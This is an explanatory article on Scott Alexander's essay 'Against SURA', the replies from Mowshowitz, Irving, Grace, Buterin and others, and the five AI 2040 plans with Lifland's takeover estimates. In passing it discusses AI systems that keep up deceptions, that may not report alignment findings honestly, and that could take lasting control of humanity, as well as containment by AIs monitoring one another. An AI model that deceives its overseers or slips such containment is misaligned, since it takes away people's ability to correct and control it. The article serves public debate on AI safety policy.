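# Scott Alexander's "Against SURA" and the dispute over stopping AI development unilaterally

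## The essay and the debate it entered

On 31 October 2026, Scott Alexander, an American psychiatrist who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, posted the essay "Against SURA" on LessWrong, an online forum whose members have argued about the dangers of advanced AI for well over a decade. Alexander coined the abbreviation SURA for "Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness", the view that anyone building powerful AI should stop now, whatever their competitors do, and warn the world about it.

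Alexander argues that people who fear advanced AI should work for a worldwide pause in its development, but should not press the most careful companies to drop out of the race alone. He thinks that if the pause never comes, much of humanity's remaining chance depends on those companies being ahead and using their lead to make their systems safe.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Alexander's definition of SURA in a long reply, *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* (2026). As Alexander defines it, SURA is the view that a company must stop developing AI even if it expects the others to carry on. Its employees should quit, including those who work on safety and those who think their employer is better than its rivals. A country should ban or heavily restrict AI progress even if it expects another country, such as China, to keep going. Alexander adds that people who hold this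 view have "no plan for what happens if race dynamics continue anyway". Few of the people he has in mind apply the label to themselves, and some say they do have a plan.

He directs these demands at people and companies that believe AI alignment is a serious and unsolved problem. He calls them "alignment-pilled".

### Alignment, racing and leads

Alignment means making an AI system's goals and behaviour match what people intend. This is hard because developers train a modern AI system by feeding a large network data, rewarding the outputs they like and testing the result, rather than writing its behaviour line by line. A system can pass every test and still behave badly in a situation that neither the training nor the tests covered.

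In *Introducing Plan A*, Alexander (2026) describes current AI systems as "slightly misaligned but still easy enough to get useful work out of". He expects the problem to grow as the systems improve, because they will act more independently, keep up deceptions better, have options that look nothing like their training, and be clever enough to draw strange general lessons from what they learned. The far end of this progression is superintelligence, AI that outperforms the best human experts at virtually every task. Alexander and most of his critics fear a misaligned takeover, in which AI systems with goals that people did not intend gain lasting control over humanity.

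Plenty of AI researchers take this possibility seriously. In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, published two weeks before his essay, Alexander (2026) cited a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at big AI conferences. Most were academics with no company affiliation. Over half put the chance of human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, at 10% or more. These are opinions, not measurements, and researchers disagree. Of the three scientists who shared the 2018 Turing Award for their work on deep learning, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio now campaign about the danger, while Yann LeCun, who runs an AI company, says he isn't worried. Putting the risk at 10% also doesn't commit a researcher to a side on SURA.

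The dispute concerns the frontier companies, the few that train the most capable models: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, xAI and some Chinese developers. They race partly because customers and investors favour whoever has the best model, and partly because they fear who else might win. In the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario and policy plan from July 2026, Thomas Larsen, Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues guess that the heads of the four American companies understand the danger and proceed anyway, "perhaps because they think they are the lesser evil".

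Alexander recounts that Dario Amodei, then an OpenAI employee, said on a podcast in 2017 that he feared an "arms race" in which companies let safety slide in order to be first. Amodei wanted the companies to cooperate. That year he hired a former public-interest lawyer, Page Hedley, who proposed to OpenAI's executives a coalition of AI developers that would eventually work with an international body. Alexander, drawing on the *New Yorker*, reports Hedley's recollection that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, kept returning to how the company could raise more money and win. Amodei later left and co-founded Anthropic, which he now runs and which is one of the leading competitors in the race he had worried about.

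Governments face the same problem on a larger scale. In Alexander's description of the American side of the AI 2040 scenario, officials see that events are getting out of control, but analysts keep telling them that if the United States slows down alone, China will continue its research and gain a dangerous advantage.

This is why so much of the dispute is about leads. A lead is the time by which one developer, or a group of developers, is ahead of its nearest rival. If one company could build a dangerously capable system in January and its closest competitor could build one in July, the first company has a six-month lead. It can stop for up to six months, put its staff and computers to work on alignment, and still be first. If it stops for a year, the competitor passes it in July, with whatever precautions it happens to take. If the two companies agree to stop together, the relevant lead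 is their joint lead over the nearest company outside the agreement, which may be longer. Alexander's fallback, which he calls Plan C, relies on a joint lead.

Nicholas Decker, an economics blogger who also rejects SURA, argues in *Three Points About AI Safety* (2026) that a company with a rival close behind will find it hard to spare the money and time that precautions take. These precautions include spending more on monitoring models during training and delaying when something looks risky. If the leaders paused now, Decker argues, the trailing companies would catch up and everyone would take more risks.

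But a company with a lead might not use it to work on safety. The AI Futures Project doubts that whoever wins the race will have much of a lead, and it does not expect the winner to slow down unilaterally to reduce the danger. If that is right, Alexander's fallback is unlikely to work.

A unilateral pause is a halt to frontier development by one company or country without a promise that others will halt. A conditional pause starts only if others agree to stop, or ends if they do not follow. A pause can be both, as when a company stops without waiting for anyone but announces that it will resume if nobody joins. Some of the sharpest disagreement over the essay is about this mixed case.

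### From *AI 2027* to the essay

Alexander had already done much of the writing for *AI 2027*, a month-by-month story of how AI development might go, which ended in either extinction or an irreversible concentration of power. The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group led by Kokotajlo, published it in April 2025 and listed Alexander as a co-author. Kokotajlo had quit OpenAI the year before. According to Alexander, Kokotajlo refused to sign a non-disparagement clause even though refusing could have cost him $2 million in equity, and he puts the chance that AI kills everyone at about 80%. Rodriguez and Cox, introducing a podcast episode about the project's later work, say millions of people have read *AI 2027*, including US Vice President JD Vance.

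The same group published *AI 2040* on 9 July 2026. This time the scenario recommended a verified deal between the United States and China that would delay superintelligence until 2040. Alexander is not among its six named authors, though it includes some of his writing. He explained in July that he had contributed less than before, a difference "of degree rather than kind", and that he and the team had left his name off partly for that reason and partly so that he could discuss the plan as he liked. He also disclosed that he had recommended grants to organisations building the technology that would verify such a deal. Alexander does not oppose slowing AI down, and he helped write one of the most detailed proposals for doing so.

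Alexander differs from his former co-authors in emphasis. The AI Futures Project accepts that choosing the lesser evil is generally correct, but declines to advocate a strategy with such a high chance of extinction or dictatorship. Kokotajlo told Axios, "We think it's still good to recommend what would actually be good", a remark that Mowshowitz praised in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*. Alexander agrees about what would be good, but his essay is largely about what to protect in case the audience does not listen.

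Calls for a slowdown spread well beyond the forums that summer and autumn. On 28 July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to pace AI development. In September, Amodei called for a coordinated slowdown, and the heads of several rival companies backed him. Cynics saw the companies' warnings as marketing, or as an attempt to get the government to shut out smaller competitors. Alexander devoted his 15 October post to rebutting them, mainly by showing that researchers outside the companies were just as worried and that the company leaders had voiced the same fears before they had companies.

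By the end of October, hardly anyone in this argument opposed the idea of a coordinated slowdown. The participants disagreed about what a worried person should ask of a single company or employee while no agreement exists. Alexander believed that a consensus for SURA was forming among rationalists, the community that grew up around LessWrong and blogs such as his own, and among effective altruists, who try to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers. Mowshowitz, who knows the same circles well, disputes that there is any consensus for devoting all effort to a global pause.

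### The replies

The exchange that followed took place almost entirely in forum posts and personal essays. The writers mostly know one another's work, and several state how confident they are, which is often not very confident. Nobody ran an experiment, so the writers rely on reasoning and whatever facts they can offer about how companies and governments behave.

Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter Don't Worry About the Vase, answered on 2 November. He thinks anyone helping to build something that might kill everyone needs a very good reason not to stop. But he says he and Alexander differ less in practice than it first appears, and he accepts what he considers Alexander's strongest point, that a global pause probably won't happen and that many of the futures that go well do so without one.

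Decker's post appeared the same day and took Alexander's side, though for different reasons. Decker is much less worried than Alexander is, and sees no realistic way for AI to kill everyone within the next three years. Mechanize, a start-up that works on automating jobs with AI, sponsored the post, but Decker promises that his views are independent of the sponsorship.

On 3 November Geoffrey Irving, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI and Google DeepMind before joining Britain's AI Security Institute, published *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (2026). He argues that Alexander attacked a weak version of the idea and admitted this deep into the essay. Irving defends a pause that one company begins alone and ends if the others do not follow. During the pause, the company's researchers would move to alignment and product work. The post scored 438 on LessWrong and drew 64 comments.

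A week later Katja Grace, a co-founder of the research group AI Impacts and the lead author of the 2024 survey, posted *Live disagreements with people around me* (2026), a list of points she says she wrote very quickly. She holds that stopping dangerous AI soon matters far more than not stopping it too much, and that a society that had paused AI would be unlikely to forget to start again. Her post scored 398. LessWrong gives some members' votes more weight than others', so neither score is a count of voters, and the forum's readers were already worried about AI. Still, the scores show that arguments for stopping had a large and friendly audience on the forum where Alexander chose to publish.

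Vitalik Buterin, the co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, published the most personal reply, *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026), on 28 November. He counts Alexander among his five greatest heroes but accuses him of abandoning the principles that made him one. Buterin interprets Plan C as the good companies racing to build dangerous AI before the bad ones do, and finds it functionally the same as the cruder, openly nationalist case for acceleration. He says he has only medium confidence in any of this, and thinks that anyone with more is "totally crazy".

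Buterin also uses SURA more narrowly than Alexander does, to mean that an employee who thinks their company is being reckless should leave at once, then explain their concerns to the media and governments. Decker takes it to mean gambling everything on stopping AI through politics. Someone could accept Buterin's rule but reject a unilateral ban by the United States, or support Irving's pause and see nothing wrong with doing safety research at Anthropic. Describing someone as "for" or "against" SURA therefore gives little idea of what they think anyone should do.

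Alexander answered Buterin on X, and on 3 December Ben Pace, who has long helped to run LessWrong, quoted part of that answer in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (2026). Pace finds Alexander's position deeply distasteful, but he observes that Alexander is "weathering a lot of criticism from people he and others respect" and says he does not want to win by volume of replies. In the quoted passage, Alexander restates that his first choice is a mutual pause agreed to by everyone, governments included, and his second is a pause that the most safety-minded companies work out among themselves. He rejects the idea that, if bargaining fails, the next step is to press the better side to surrender.

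## The five plans in AI 2040 and how Alexander regroups them

Alexander's first and second choices both come from AI 2040. Its six authors recommend one plan and sketch four others. The five plans diverge in 2029, when AI is about to take over AI research. The authors treat each plan as something the US government does or fails to do. The AI Futures Project calls Plan A "primarily a recommendation, not a prediction". The authors recommend the steps governments take and forecast what would follow.

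### A verified slowdown

In the scenario's early chapters, nobody controls the AI race. Congress passes an AI transparency law in 2027, but it changes little. By 2028, AI is the biggest issue in the presidential election, and the data centres under construction cost twice the US military budget. In 2029, the president offers China a deal to end the race, and China accepts. Its leaders were worried about lost jobs, social unrest, uncontrolled AI, and what the United States might do to them if it reached superintelligence first.

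Neither government trusts the other, so the deal relies on things inspectors can count, mainly chips. The Japanese consultant Ryuta Hamamoto describes the sequence in *What Is AI 2040?* (2026), a guide to the scenario and its supplements. Owners of large data centres and their suppliers publicly declare their big purchases and sales. The first declarations cover companies that bought the equivalent of more than 10,000 H100s (an Nvidia chip that the scenario uses as a unit of computing power, or "compute"), about $100 million of hardware. Within a year the declarations cover every company with more than 0.001% of the world's compute, roughly $18 million worth. Analysts in many countries study the lists, and each side sends inspectors to the other's sites.

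About 1% of chip sales cannot be traced, mostly because smugglers kept no records of their customers or because owners have scrapped the chips. Satellite images reveal data centres holding half of these chips. For the rest, both governments offer cash and a legal amnesty to anyone who comes forward.

All new training stops while the counting goes on. Companies can keep running their existing models, and inspectors from each side fit devices in the other's data centres to check that nobody is training a new one. By the end of the year, each side is confident that the other is hiding no more than about 1% of AI compute. Most of the world then joins the agreement, and AI 2040 calls its members the Consortium.

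In his July introduction, Alexander estimates that the two governments could find 98.5% of existing chips. The project calculates that a cheater would need more than a decade to turn the other 1.5% into a decisive advantage. So the deal can work even if some chips stay hidden, as long as it achieves its purpose before the hidden projects catch up.

AI research restarts in 2030, slowly and in public. Companies publish how they train each frontier model, but customers' use of the models stays private. If rivals and auditors can see the training, a company will struggle to build a secret loyalty into a model, and somebody is likely to raise the alarm when a method looks dangerous. Publication also lets dozens of companies in many countries catch up with the leaders. To go further, developers have to present a safety case, a reasoned argument with evidence that a system is safe enough. The parties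 divide the world's compute and robots, with 35% for the United States, 20% for China and 45% for everyone else.

In the scenario, AI systems match the best human experts in every field by 2035, and the Consortium pauses capability development a second time to work on alignment. Until then, developers have relied heavily on containing systems they don't fully trust. AIs of different lineages monitor one another, and teams of testers keep trying to break the safeguards. But as the systems improve, it gets harder to be sure that containment works. Alignment becomes a science in 2038, people begin to trust AI systems in 2039, and from 2040 regulators let developers proceed carefully to superintelligence. In the scenario's good ending, people have handed so much over to AI that they couldn't shut it all down if they wanted to.

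"Slow" is relative here, since the scenario's economy grows by about 50% in 2032 alone. James Pethokoukis of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, doubts that any realistic scenario includes such growth. The plan's timing is a bigger problem. In September 2026 Kokotajlo told a US Senate subcommittee that he saw about a 50% chance of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028. If it comes that soon, the scenario's president makes the offer to China too late.

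### Chips instead of algorithms

Developers can improve AI by using more compute or by finding algorithms that get more out of the same compute. The authors want progress under the deal to come mostly from compute, because a leaked algorithm can't be recalled, while a giant data centre stays in one place, draws a conspicuous amount of power and can be switched off.

AI 2040 then borrows an idea from nuclear deterrence, called "mutually assured compute destruction". The United States and China agree to build their new data centres where the other side's forces could easily reach them, with China building in Canada and the United States in Mongolia. If the deal collapses, the United States and Canada move to seize the Chinese data centres, and China destroys them first so that the United States can't use them. In Mongolia, the United States likewise destroys its own data centres before China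 can seize them. A government that broke the deal in order to race would therefore start without much of its hardware. The project's September summary for policymakers calls for a simpler measure, self-destruct switches on data centres.

The drawback of this choice is a world full of chips, the equivalent of 60 billion H100s by 2034. If somebody then found a far more efficient algorithm, it would have much more hardware to run on than in a world that had restricted chips and let algorithms improve. A staff member at Lightcone, the organisation behind LessWrong, who had worked on the scenario for months, would rather have governments heavily restrict the supply of compute and let algorithmic research continue at whatever pace the scarcity allowed. The staff member thinks this could gain 15 to 30 years on its own in many possible futures. That is a guess in a forum comment, but if it is roughly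 right, this variant gains more time than AI 2040's Plan A does.

Other readers objected to making the research public. One wanted penalties for spreading new AI findings, as governments have imposed for radar and nuclear weapons, and put the chance of extinction at 95% if anyone discovers a very efficient route to superintelligence. But if only the US and Chinese governments knew of such an algorithm, each could run it without the other finding out, and the deal would depend on trust, which it was supposed to make unnecessary. Kokotajlo added that restricting speech would make it harder for the public to judge AI risks and safety cases. He was open to a stricter regime if there were political will for it.

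### Racing, burning the lead, sabotage and shutdown

Plan D is the race, in which the companies automate AI research and continue at nearly full speed while spending at least 1% of their resources on safety. If they spend less than 1%, the authors call it Plan E. An AI that can do a programmer's job arrives in early 2030 and superintelligence in early 2031, by which time AI software research runs 10,000 times faster than today. The authors call this plan "atrocious". They expect the companies to lose control of their systems, although one of the six authors puts the chance at only about 40%. If the companies kept control, a chief executive or a president would be strongly tempted to become a dictator. Other powers might also start a world war if they saw that the United States was about to dominate them.

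In AI 2040's Plan C, "Burn the Lead", the president promises strong regulation and spends a year talking to companies, China and other governments. The talks fail because China insists on checking compliance for itself and the United States won't let Chinese inspectors into American data centres. The leading American company grudgingly pauses on the brink of full automation. Its competitors catch up, China closes in, and the companies tell the president that they can spend 20% of their compute on safety and still move faster than China. AI systems then go back to building better AI systems. AI 2040 calls this "better than Plan D, but still a bad plan", because a few months is too little for safety teams that are small, rushed and too optimistic about their own work.

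The variant C+ adds domestic regulation. A supplement to the scenario by Eli Lifland, one of AI 2040's authors, sets the threshold for C+ at a slowdown of two months or more, compared with one month for a company acting without new laws. Even a two-month slowdown takes fairly strong rules. In November Amodei proposed that developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next one. Lifland's *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) estimates the effect using the project's forecasting model. If the rule began in January 2027 and covered every small improvement, which Lifland calls a generous assumption, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Both estimates are medians of wide ranges. Since August the project has put more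 weight on domestic rules, as a first step that governments could later extend into an international deal. Its suggestions include a temporary pause on improving frontier models and a requirement to devote perhaps 25% of compute to safety work that outsiders can see.

In Plan B, the United States lengthens its lead by sabotaging China's AI programme, first with cyberattacks and later physically, and spends the extra time on safety. The president merges the big American companies' staff, chips and algorithms into one project and gives other countries the choice of joining or becoming adversaries. By 2031 the president must choose between handing control to the AI systems and escalating towards war. The authors have "complicated feelings" about the plan. Done well, it might allow a longer slowdown than Plan C. But it could start a war, and a government could easily carry out the sabotage and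 skip the slowdown.

In Plan S, the shutdown, a new president declares that "what we need is for nobody to build god", and China agrees to a global moratorium. Existing models keep running, and people can use them about twice as much, since companies no longer need the chips for training. Governments ban research into better algorithms. By the end of 2030 the agreement covers 99% of the world's AI compute and every advanced chip factory. Covert projects still appear, but computer scientists come to shun AI research much as biologists shun human cloning, and progress slows at least tenfold. AI 2040 is sympathetic to this plan and says it might be better than its own.

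### Lifland's estimates

The supplement, "Comparing Possible Plans", gives numbers for most of this, and the table lists them as Hamamoto reports them. Takeoff is the time between an AI that can automate coding and one capable of taking over. The takeoff column and the next two give Lifland's medians, assuming somebody attempts the plan from early 2029. The odds that each plan happens are the range across Lifland, Kokotajlo, Larsen, Romeo Dean and Ryan Greenblatt. The last column gives Alexander's heading for each plan.

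| Plan in AI 2040 | Length of takeoff | Chance of avoiding misaligned takeover | Chance of a great future | Authors' odds that it happens | Alexander's heading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: verified slowdown | about 6 years | 72% | 42% | 3–15% | Plan A |
| B: sabotage China | about 3 years (physical attacks) or 2 (cyber only) | 50% | 25% | 8–15% | Plan C |
| C+: domestic regulation | about 1.5 years | 45% | 25% | 8–25% | Plan C |
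| C: burn the lead | about 1.1 years | 40% | 20% | 10–20% | Plan C |
| D: race | about 1 year | 25% | 10% | 25–50% | "sort of" Plan C |
| S: shut it all down | no estimate | no estimate | no estimate | counted under "Other" | Plan A |

Lifland is "very much not confident" in the precise figures, but he is confident that AI 2040's Plan A is substantially better than Plans B to D. Hamamoto's first version gave 42% as the team's estimate of the plan's chance of success. A later correction explains that the figure applies only if governments try the plan, which the authors think unlikely. All five authors consider the race the most likely path.

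The table implies that Lifland sees a 60% chance of misaligned takeover under AI 2040's Plan C, while the scenario's text puts his estimate at about 50%. His co-authors' estimates for that plan are much further apart, at roughly 70% for Larsen and Kokotajlo and about 20% for Greenblatt. They nearly agree on AI 2040's Plan A, with estimates between 19% and 30%. So the people who devised these plans disagree most about the kind of plan that Alexander wants to keep available. By Greenblatt's estimates, burning the lead under Plan C is almost as safe from takeover as the verified slowdown in Plan A.

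The comparison is also uneven, because *AI 2040* works out its preferred plan year by year and only sketches the others. It argues that most AI policies look worse once someone writes down in detail how they would succeed, and by that reasoning the sketched plans may have undiscovered flaws. The day after publication, Larsen (2026) asked in *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work* for competing plans in the same format, especially any that might match the project's own.

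### Slowdown or shutdown

Plan S has no estimates in the table, but it drew some of the liveliest argument on LessWrong. Kokotajlo told one critic that he and his coauthors had included it because it was a serious proposal and might even be better than Plan A. They still prefer Plan A, mainly because they don't expect a shutdown to last.

Lifland estimates a 35–40% chance that an international deal dissolves or largely stops working within five years, with wide error bars. If a deal failed after three years, researchers would have done much more alignment work under AI 2040's Plan A than under Plan S, because Plan A would have given them steadily better AI systems to use. Lifland also guesses that a shutdown would fail sooner, because better AI could help governments build the technology that keeps a deal stable. He isn't sure of this, since AI progress could also destabilize the deal.

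If his five-year risk stayed the same in each later five-year period, a deal would have about a 40% chance of still working after ten years and less than a 10% chance after thirty. The risk might fall once governments got used to the arrangement, but these odds show why the authors are in a hurry. Alexander had the same worry in July, when he thought the biggest danger for AI 2040's Plan A was going too slowly and having the deal collapse first. He noted that the START nuclear arms treaties between Russia and the United States held for decades before the last one ended in 2026, while the Iran nuclear deal lasted barely two years.

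People who prefer the shutdown put more weight on the chance of a fatal mistake. "Don't train new AI" is a simple rule, as Lifland and his co-authors concede. AI 2040's Plan A requires regulators to tell good safety cases from bad ones repeatedly for years, across dozens of companies, and nobody yet knows how to write regulations that can do this. A single careless approval could be fatal. Some critics also doubt that better AI would speed up alignment research much, because in their experience AI isn't good at the parts that hold it back. And today's level of capability is a natural place for countries to agree to stop, while a later stopping point would be harder to agree on.

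One reader suggested using the extra decades to make humans more intelligent, and compared the present understanding of alignment to the ancient Greeks' prospects of landing on the Moon. Kokotajlo thought making humans more intelligent mattered less than its supporters believe. A few brilliant children might grow up to build superintelligence faster. Under a century-long ban, he said, a large increase in everybody's intelligence would be very unlikely even 60 years from now. The critic's position is stronger if alignment is that far off, since a decade of good research would then achieve little.

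The two camps disagree less than their names suggest. The version of Plan S that the authors like best halts progress for at least three to five years, then resumes it much more slowly than in AI 2040's Plan A. Even with a durable deal, Lifland would want superintelligence within about 30 to 100 years, because pandemics, nuclear war and covert AI projects would still threaten the world during the wait.

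### Alexander's two headings

In *Against SURA* (2026), Alexander groups the five plans into two. His Plan A covers AI 2040's Plan A, Plan S and other routes to a global pause, "hopefully lasting decades". During the pause, people would work on alignment or human intelligence, or strengthen the pause until it could last indefinitely. His Plan C is for a world that has failed to get a global pause, and covers sabotage, domestic regulation, burning the lead and, more or less, the race. Mowshowitz summarizes Plan C as "everything else".

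The division suits Alexander's purpose because the plans under each heading need different preparations. A treaty needs public support, informed politicians and ways to verify compliance. A last-minute pause among companies needs leaders who take alignment seriously, a long lead and good alignment teams.

But AI 2040's own Plan A is a managed slowdown rather than a decades-long halt. Rodriguez and Cox describe it as "roughly a decade of slower, transparent development". Training stops for about a year at the start, and then companies build AI as capable as the best human experts. Someone who thinks expert-level AI is too dangerous to build would reject this plan but count as a supporter of Alexander's Plan A. The merger also fits poorly with Alexander's warning in July about going too slowly, because he now hopes for a pause several times longer than the one he feared might not hold.

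The plans under his other heading differ more. One risks war with China, another needs an act of Congress, and a third needs only a company that is willing to wait. By Lifland's figures, the best of them has twice the worst one's chance of avoiding takeover. Alexander himself describes a narrower plan than the heading covers, in which the leading safety-minded companies pause together for as long as their joint lead allows, then release their system at the last moment. This is closest to AI 2040's Plan C, with a group of companies in place of one. If the companies in the lead don't care much about alignment, the same race ends in Plan D. The phrase "burn the lead" also leaves out the racing that comes first, which is much of what Vitalik Buterin objects to.

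The AI Futures Project itself has a different fallback, which Lifland described on 1 December. He wrote that the best course is for the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, then try very hard to negotiate AI 2040's Plan A or Plan S. The pause would come before China had promised anything, and would buy time and show China that the United States is serious. Development would resume only if the talks failed and China's leaders seemed determined to race whatever happened. Under this last resort, Plan B, the United States would proceed as slowly as it could without losing and try to slow China down. Lifland doesn't think a domestic slowdown can make the risk very small, because alignment probably needs many years and the American lead over China is much shorter.

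## Alexander's case against demanding a unilateral stop

Lifland proposes an American pause that would end if China insisted on racing. By contrast, SURA, in the definition that Mowshowitz quotes from the essay, holds that stopping and raising awareness is "the only ethical course" for companies, employees and countries, whatever their rivals do.

Demands for a unilateral stop work only on people who already believe AI is dangerous. An argument that assumes alignment is hard won't persuade company leaders who think it is a minor engineering problem. Most of Alexander's case follows from this, since a successful campaign would remove careful people from the race and leave careless ones in it.

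The definition is also strict enough to exclude someone who thinks Anthropic should stop for six months and see who joins, or someone who wants capabilities researchers to quit and alignment researchers to stay. This is why Irving accuses Alexander of attacking a weak version of the unilateral pause.

### The argument

Before criticising the essay, Mowshowitz set out its reasoning in what he calls an "ITT summary". ITT stands for "ideological Turing test", which a person passes by stating an opponent's view so well that its supporters would take them for one of their own. Drawing on that summary, the argument runs roughly like this:

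1. A global pause would be best, and people should try to get one.
2. It probably won't happen, so a large share of the futures that go well are ones in which the fallback worked.
3. The fallback depends on people at the leading companies taking alignment seriously.
4. If those people stop or resign and nobody else does, less careful people take over the lead.
5. SURA therefore all but gives up the fallback to improve the odds of a global pause.
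6. It doesn't improve those odds either. It makes them worse.

Alexander concludes that people should campaign for the global pause while preparing the fallback, which he considers both the correct and the traditional strategy.

An example with invented numbers shows the tradeoff. Suppose a global pause has a 10% chance of happening, and humanity's chance of a good outcome is 70% with a pause and 40% without one. The overall chance is then 43%, and 36 of those 43 points come from worlds with no pause. Now suppose SURA persuades enough careful people to leave that the chance without a pause drops from 40% to 30%. To offset this, the campaign would have to raise the odds of a global pause from 10% to about 33%, which is a large increase for resignations to produce.

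Suppose instead that humanity has only a 5% chance without a pause, and that SURA cuts this in half. To break even, the campaign then has to raise the odds of a pause from 10% to just over 13%. Two people who agree on how this tradeoff works but disagree about how hard alignment is can reach opposite conclusions about whether an Anthropic employee should resign.

Both calculations assume that SURA damages the fallback, but Mowshowitz isn't convinced that it does. He accepts that an action can help one plan and hurt the other, but thinks this is often false of the actions Alexander has in mind. He thinks extreme forms of SURA could hurt the fallback and reasonable forms would probably help it, though he calls the direction of the effect unclear. If he is right, these actions involve no tradeoff between the two plans. For instance, a public resignation might frighten the remaining executives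 into giving the alignment team more resources.

He agrees that the world as a whole should pursue both plans, but adds that this doesn't require every individual or group to do so. A campaigner can reasonably spend all their time on a treaty and leave the fallback to others. This is a fair point, but it only partly answers Alexander, who objects less to campaigners specialising than to their telling people working on the fallback to stop.

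Decker offers some support for the premise about staff, expecting companies to take costly precautions mostly for ideological reasons. If customers and investors won't pay for safety, somebody inside the company has to want it. Alexander made a more mundane version of the point in a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum, where he called it "kind of trivial" that AI companies are open to persuasion. They already have alignment teams, and he assumes they have budget meetings that decide how much those teams get. Someone who has resigned in protest no longer has a part in those decisions.

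According to Irving, who disagrees, Alexander also thinks a conditional pause is easier to get than an unconditional one. The reasoning is presumably that a company willing to stop whatever its rivals did would also stop if they stopped with it, while other companies would stop only if their rivals did. So anyone persuasive enough to get a company to stop alone could have asked for a mutual pause and risked less. Irving replies that a conditional promise commits a company to act on ambiguous evidence about its rivals, which companies tend not to do.

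### What a supporter of SURA has to believe

Alexander thinks SURA makes sense only to someone who holds some combination of four beliefs. Mowshowitz lists these as the beliefs that alignment is close to hopeless, at least in a race; that racing to superintelligence is wrong in itself; that racing uses up valuable time; and that resignations raise awareness and help bring about a pause. Alexander has answered them in posts, comments and replies over several years.

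Someone who thinks alignment has almost no chance in a race loses little by giving up the fallback. Alexander is more hopeful, partly because he expects AI systems to help. In his forum comment, he assumes a slow takeoff, in which AI advances by a full model generation every few months for about a year before any period when such jumps take days. He asks how far 10,000 copies of GPT-6 could get on alignment in a "subjective century", meaning a hundred years' worth of thinking done in much less calendar time. This is a better question than whether alignment is easy or hard, because it identifies what the two sides disagree about. If alignment mostly requires a large amount of research, a pause of a few months with that much AI labour could be worth decades. If it requires an insight that the AI systems can't produce, or can't be trusted to report honestly, the extra copies don't help much.

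Mowshowitz is very uncertain whether alignment can succeed in a race. He respects the people who think it is doomed and says they have good arguments, but he isn't fully convinced. He adds that building superintelligence could go terribly even if somebody solves alignment, which would weaken the case for the fallback.

Alexander gave his fullest answer to the moral belief in his reply to Vitalik Buterin, which Pace quotes at length. It consists of four analogies:

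- He considers both big American parties evil and dishonest, but he supports the Democrats as the lesser evil. The equivalent of SURA would be to tell good citizens to stop voting for them, or to tell Democratic candidates to drop out in a way that hands Republicans the election.
- War is evil and countries should take great pains to avoid it. He still wouldn't demand that Ukraine surrender, that good people desert its army, or that good arms manufacturers refuse to supply it.
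- He would like every country to sign a treaty giving up nuclear weapons. He doesn't think any country should give up all of its own while its enemies keep theirs.
- He hates Twitter and wishes nobody used it. He stays, and doesn't ask honest people to leave, because bad people would then dominate the public square.

In each case, the harm continues after the good people withdraw, and it is worse without them. Alexander concedes that none of the analogies is perfect. The biggest difference is that AI companies are building something that might kill everyone if it goes wrong in their own labs, and Ukraine's arms suppliers are not. Pace offers rival analogies in which the lesser evil is also building the doomsday device. The nuclear example is closest to the AI race, because both involve a weapon that could be catastrophic in anyone's hands. But a company that keeps racing adds much more to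 the danger than a country that keeps its warheads in storage.

One objection to racing is that it leaves less time for alignment research, because each advance by a careful company brings dangerous systems closer and rivals learn from it. Alexander considered this in 2022, when he asked readers of his blog whether they would rather see OpenAI reach superintelligence in 2040 or Facebook reach it in 2044. He would welcome four more years of alignment research, but he feared that Facebook would be less willing to use the results. He admitted that he had made up the dates, and wrote that if the real choice were between 2030 and 2060, the extra thirty years might transform alignment research so thoroughly that even sceptics would pay attention. So he accepts that time is valuable, and his answer to the objection depends on a unilateral stop gaining only a little of it.

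Under his fallback, the companies are also supposed to save their pause for the end, when they will have much more capable systems to study and put to work. On this view, stopping now would use up the pause when it is less useful.

Alexander holds that SURA lowers the odds of a global pause, contrary to the belief that resignations help. An argument he made in 2022 would apply here. Most AI researchers outside the safety field were then neutral or friendly towards it, and he worried that open hostility to AI companies would make them see safety advocates the way Texas oilmen see environmentalists. The safety field recruits from those researchers. It is less clear whether this argument still holds after a year in which company heads themselves called for a slowdown, since a researcher can now want one without opposing their employer.

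Mowshowitz notes that SURA might still be a good idea even if all four beliefs were false, because the list isn't exhaustive. That is logically correct, but the four beliefs cover most of what SURA's supporters say, and the belief about alignment has the largest effect on the arithmetic.

### How Alexander's Plan C would run

Vitalik Buterin summarises Alexander's fallback in four stages. Safety-minded companies first race to widen their lead over the others as far as they can. When AI is about to become dangerously superintelligent, they agree among themselves to pause (if there is only one such company, it pauses alone). They then put all their effort into making a single AI system as safe as possible. Finally, they release it, in Alexander's words, "at the last possible moment" before less careful companies overtake them.

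Buterin, a critic, describes the first stage as a "race," but it is hard to see how a company could keep a lead without doing something like racing.

Suppose two safety-minded companies could both build a dangerous system in March, and their nearest careless rival could build one in October. They develop at full speed until March, stop together, and work on alignment until late September, when they release whatever they have. This gives them almost seven months for alignment, provided they have judged the rival's progress correctly. If the rival will actually finish in July, a September release is too late. To allow for error, prudent companies would release earlier, perhaps in June, which cuts the time for alignment by more than half. They might also want to stop before March, in case they reach the dangerous threshold sooner than they expect. So the companies will be able to use only part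 of their estimated lead.

The plan also assumes that releasing a carefully built superintelligence first makes the world safer, even though careless companies are about to build their own. If the first system can't protect people from the later ones, the plan achieves little beyond gaining a few months.

The lettered plans have a forerunner that put a number on the lead. Ryan Greenblatt, one of AI 2040's authors, had sorted the possibilities by how much political will each would take, as Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, set out:

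| Greenblatt's 2025 plan | Who acts | Time for safety work |
|---|---|---|
| Plan A | governments, through strong international cooperation | 10 years |
| Plan B | the US government, which secures a lead | 1 to 3 years |
| Plan C | the leading AI company | 2 to 9 months |
| Plan D | a small team inside a company that otherwise cares little | almost none, and limited compute |

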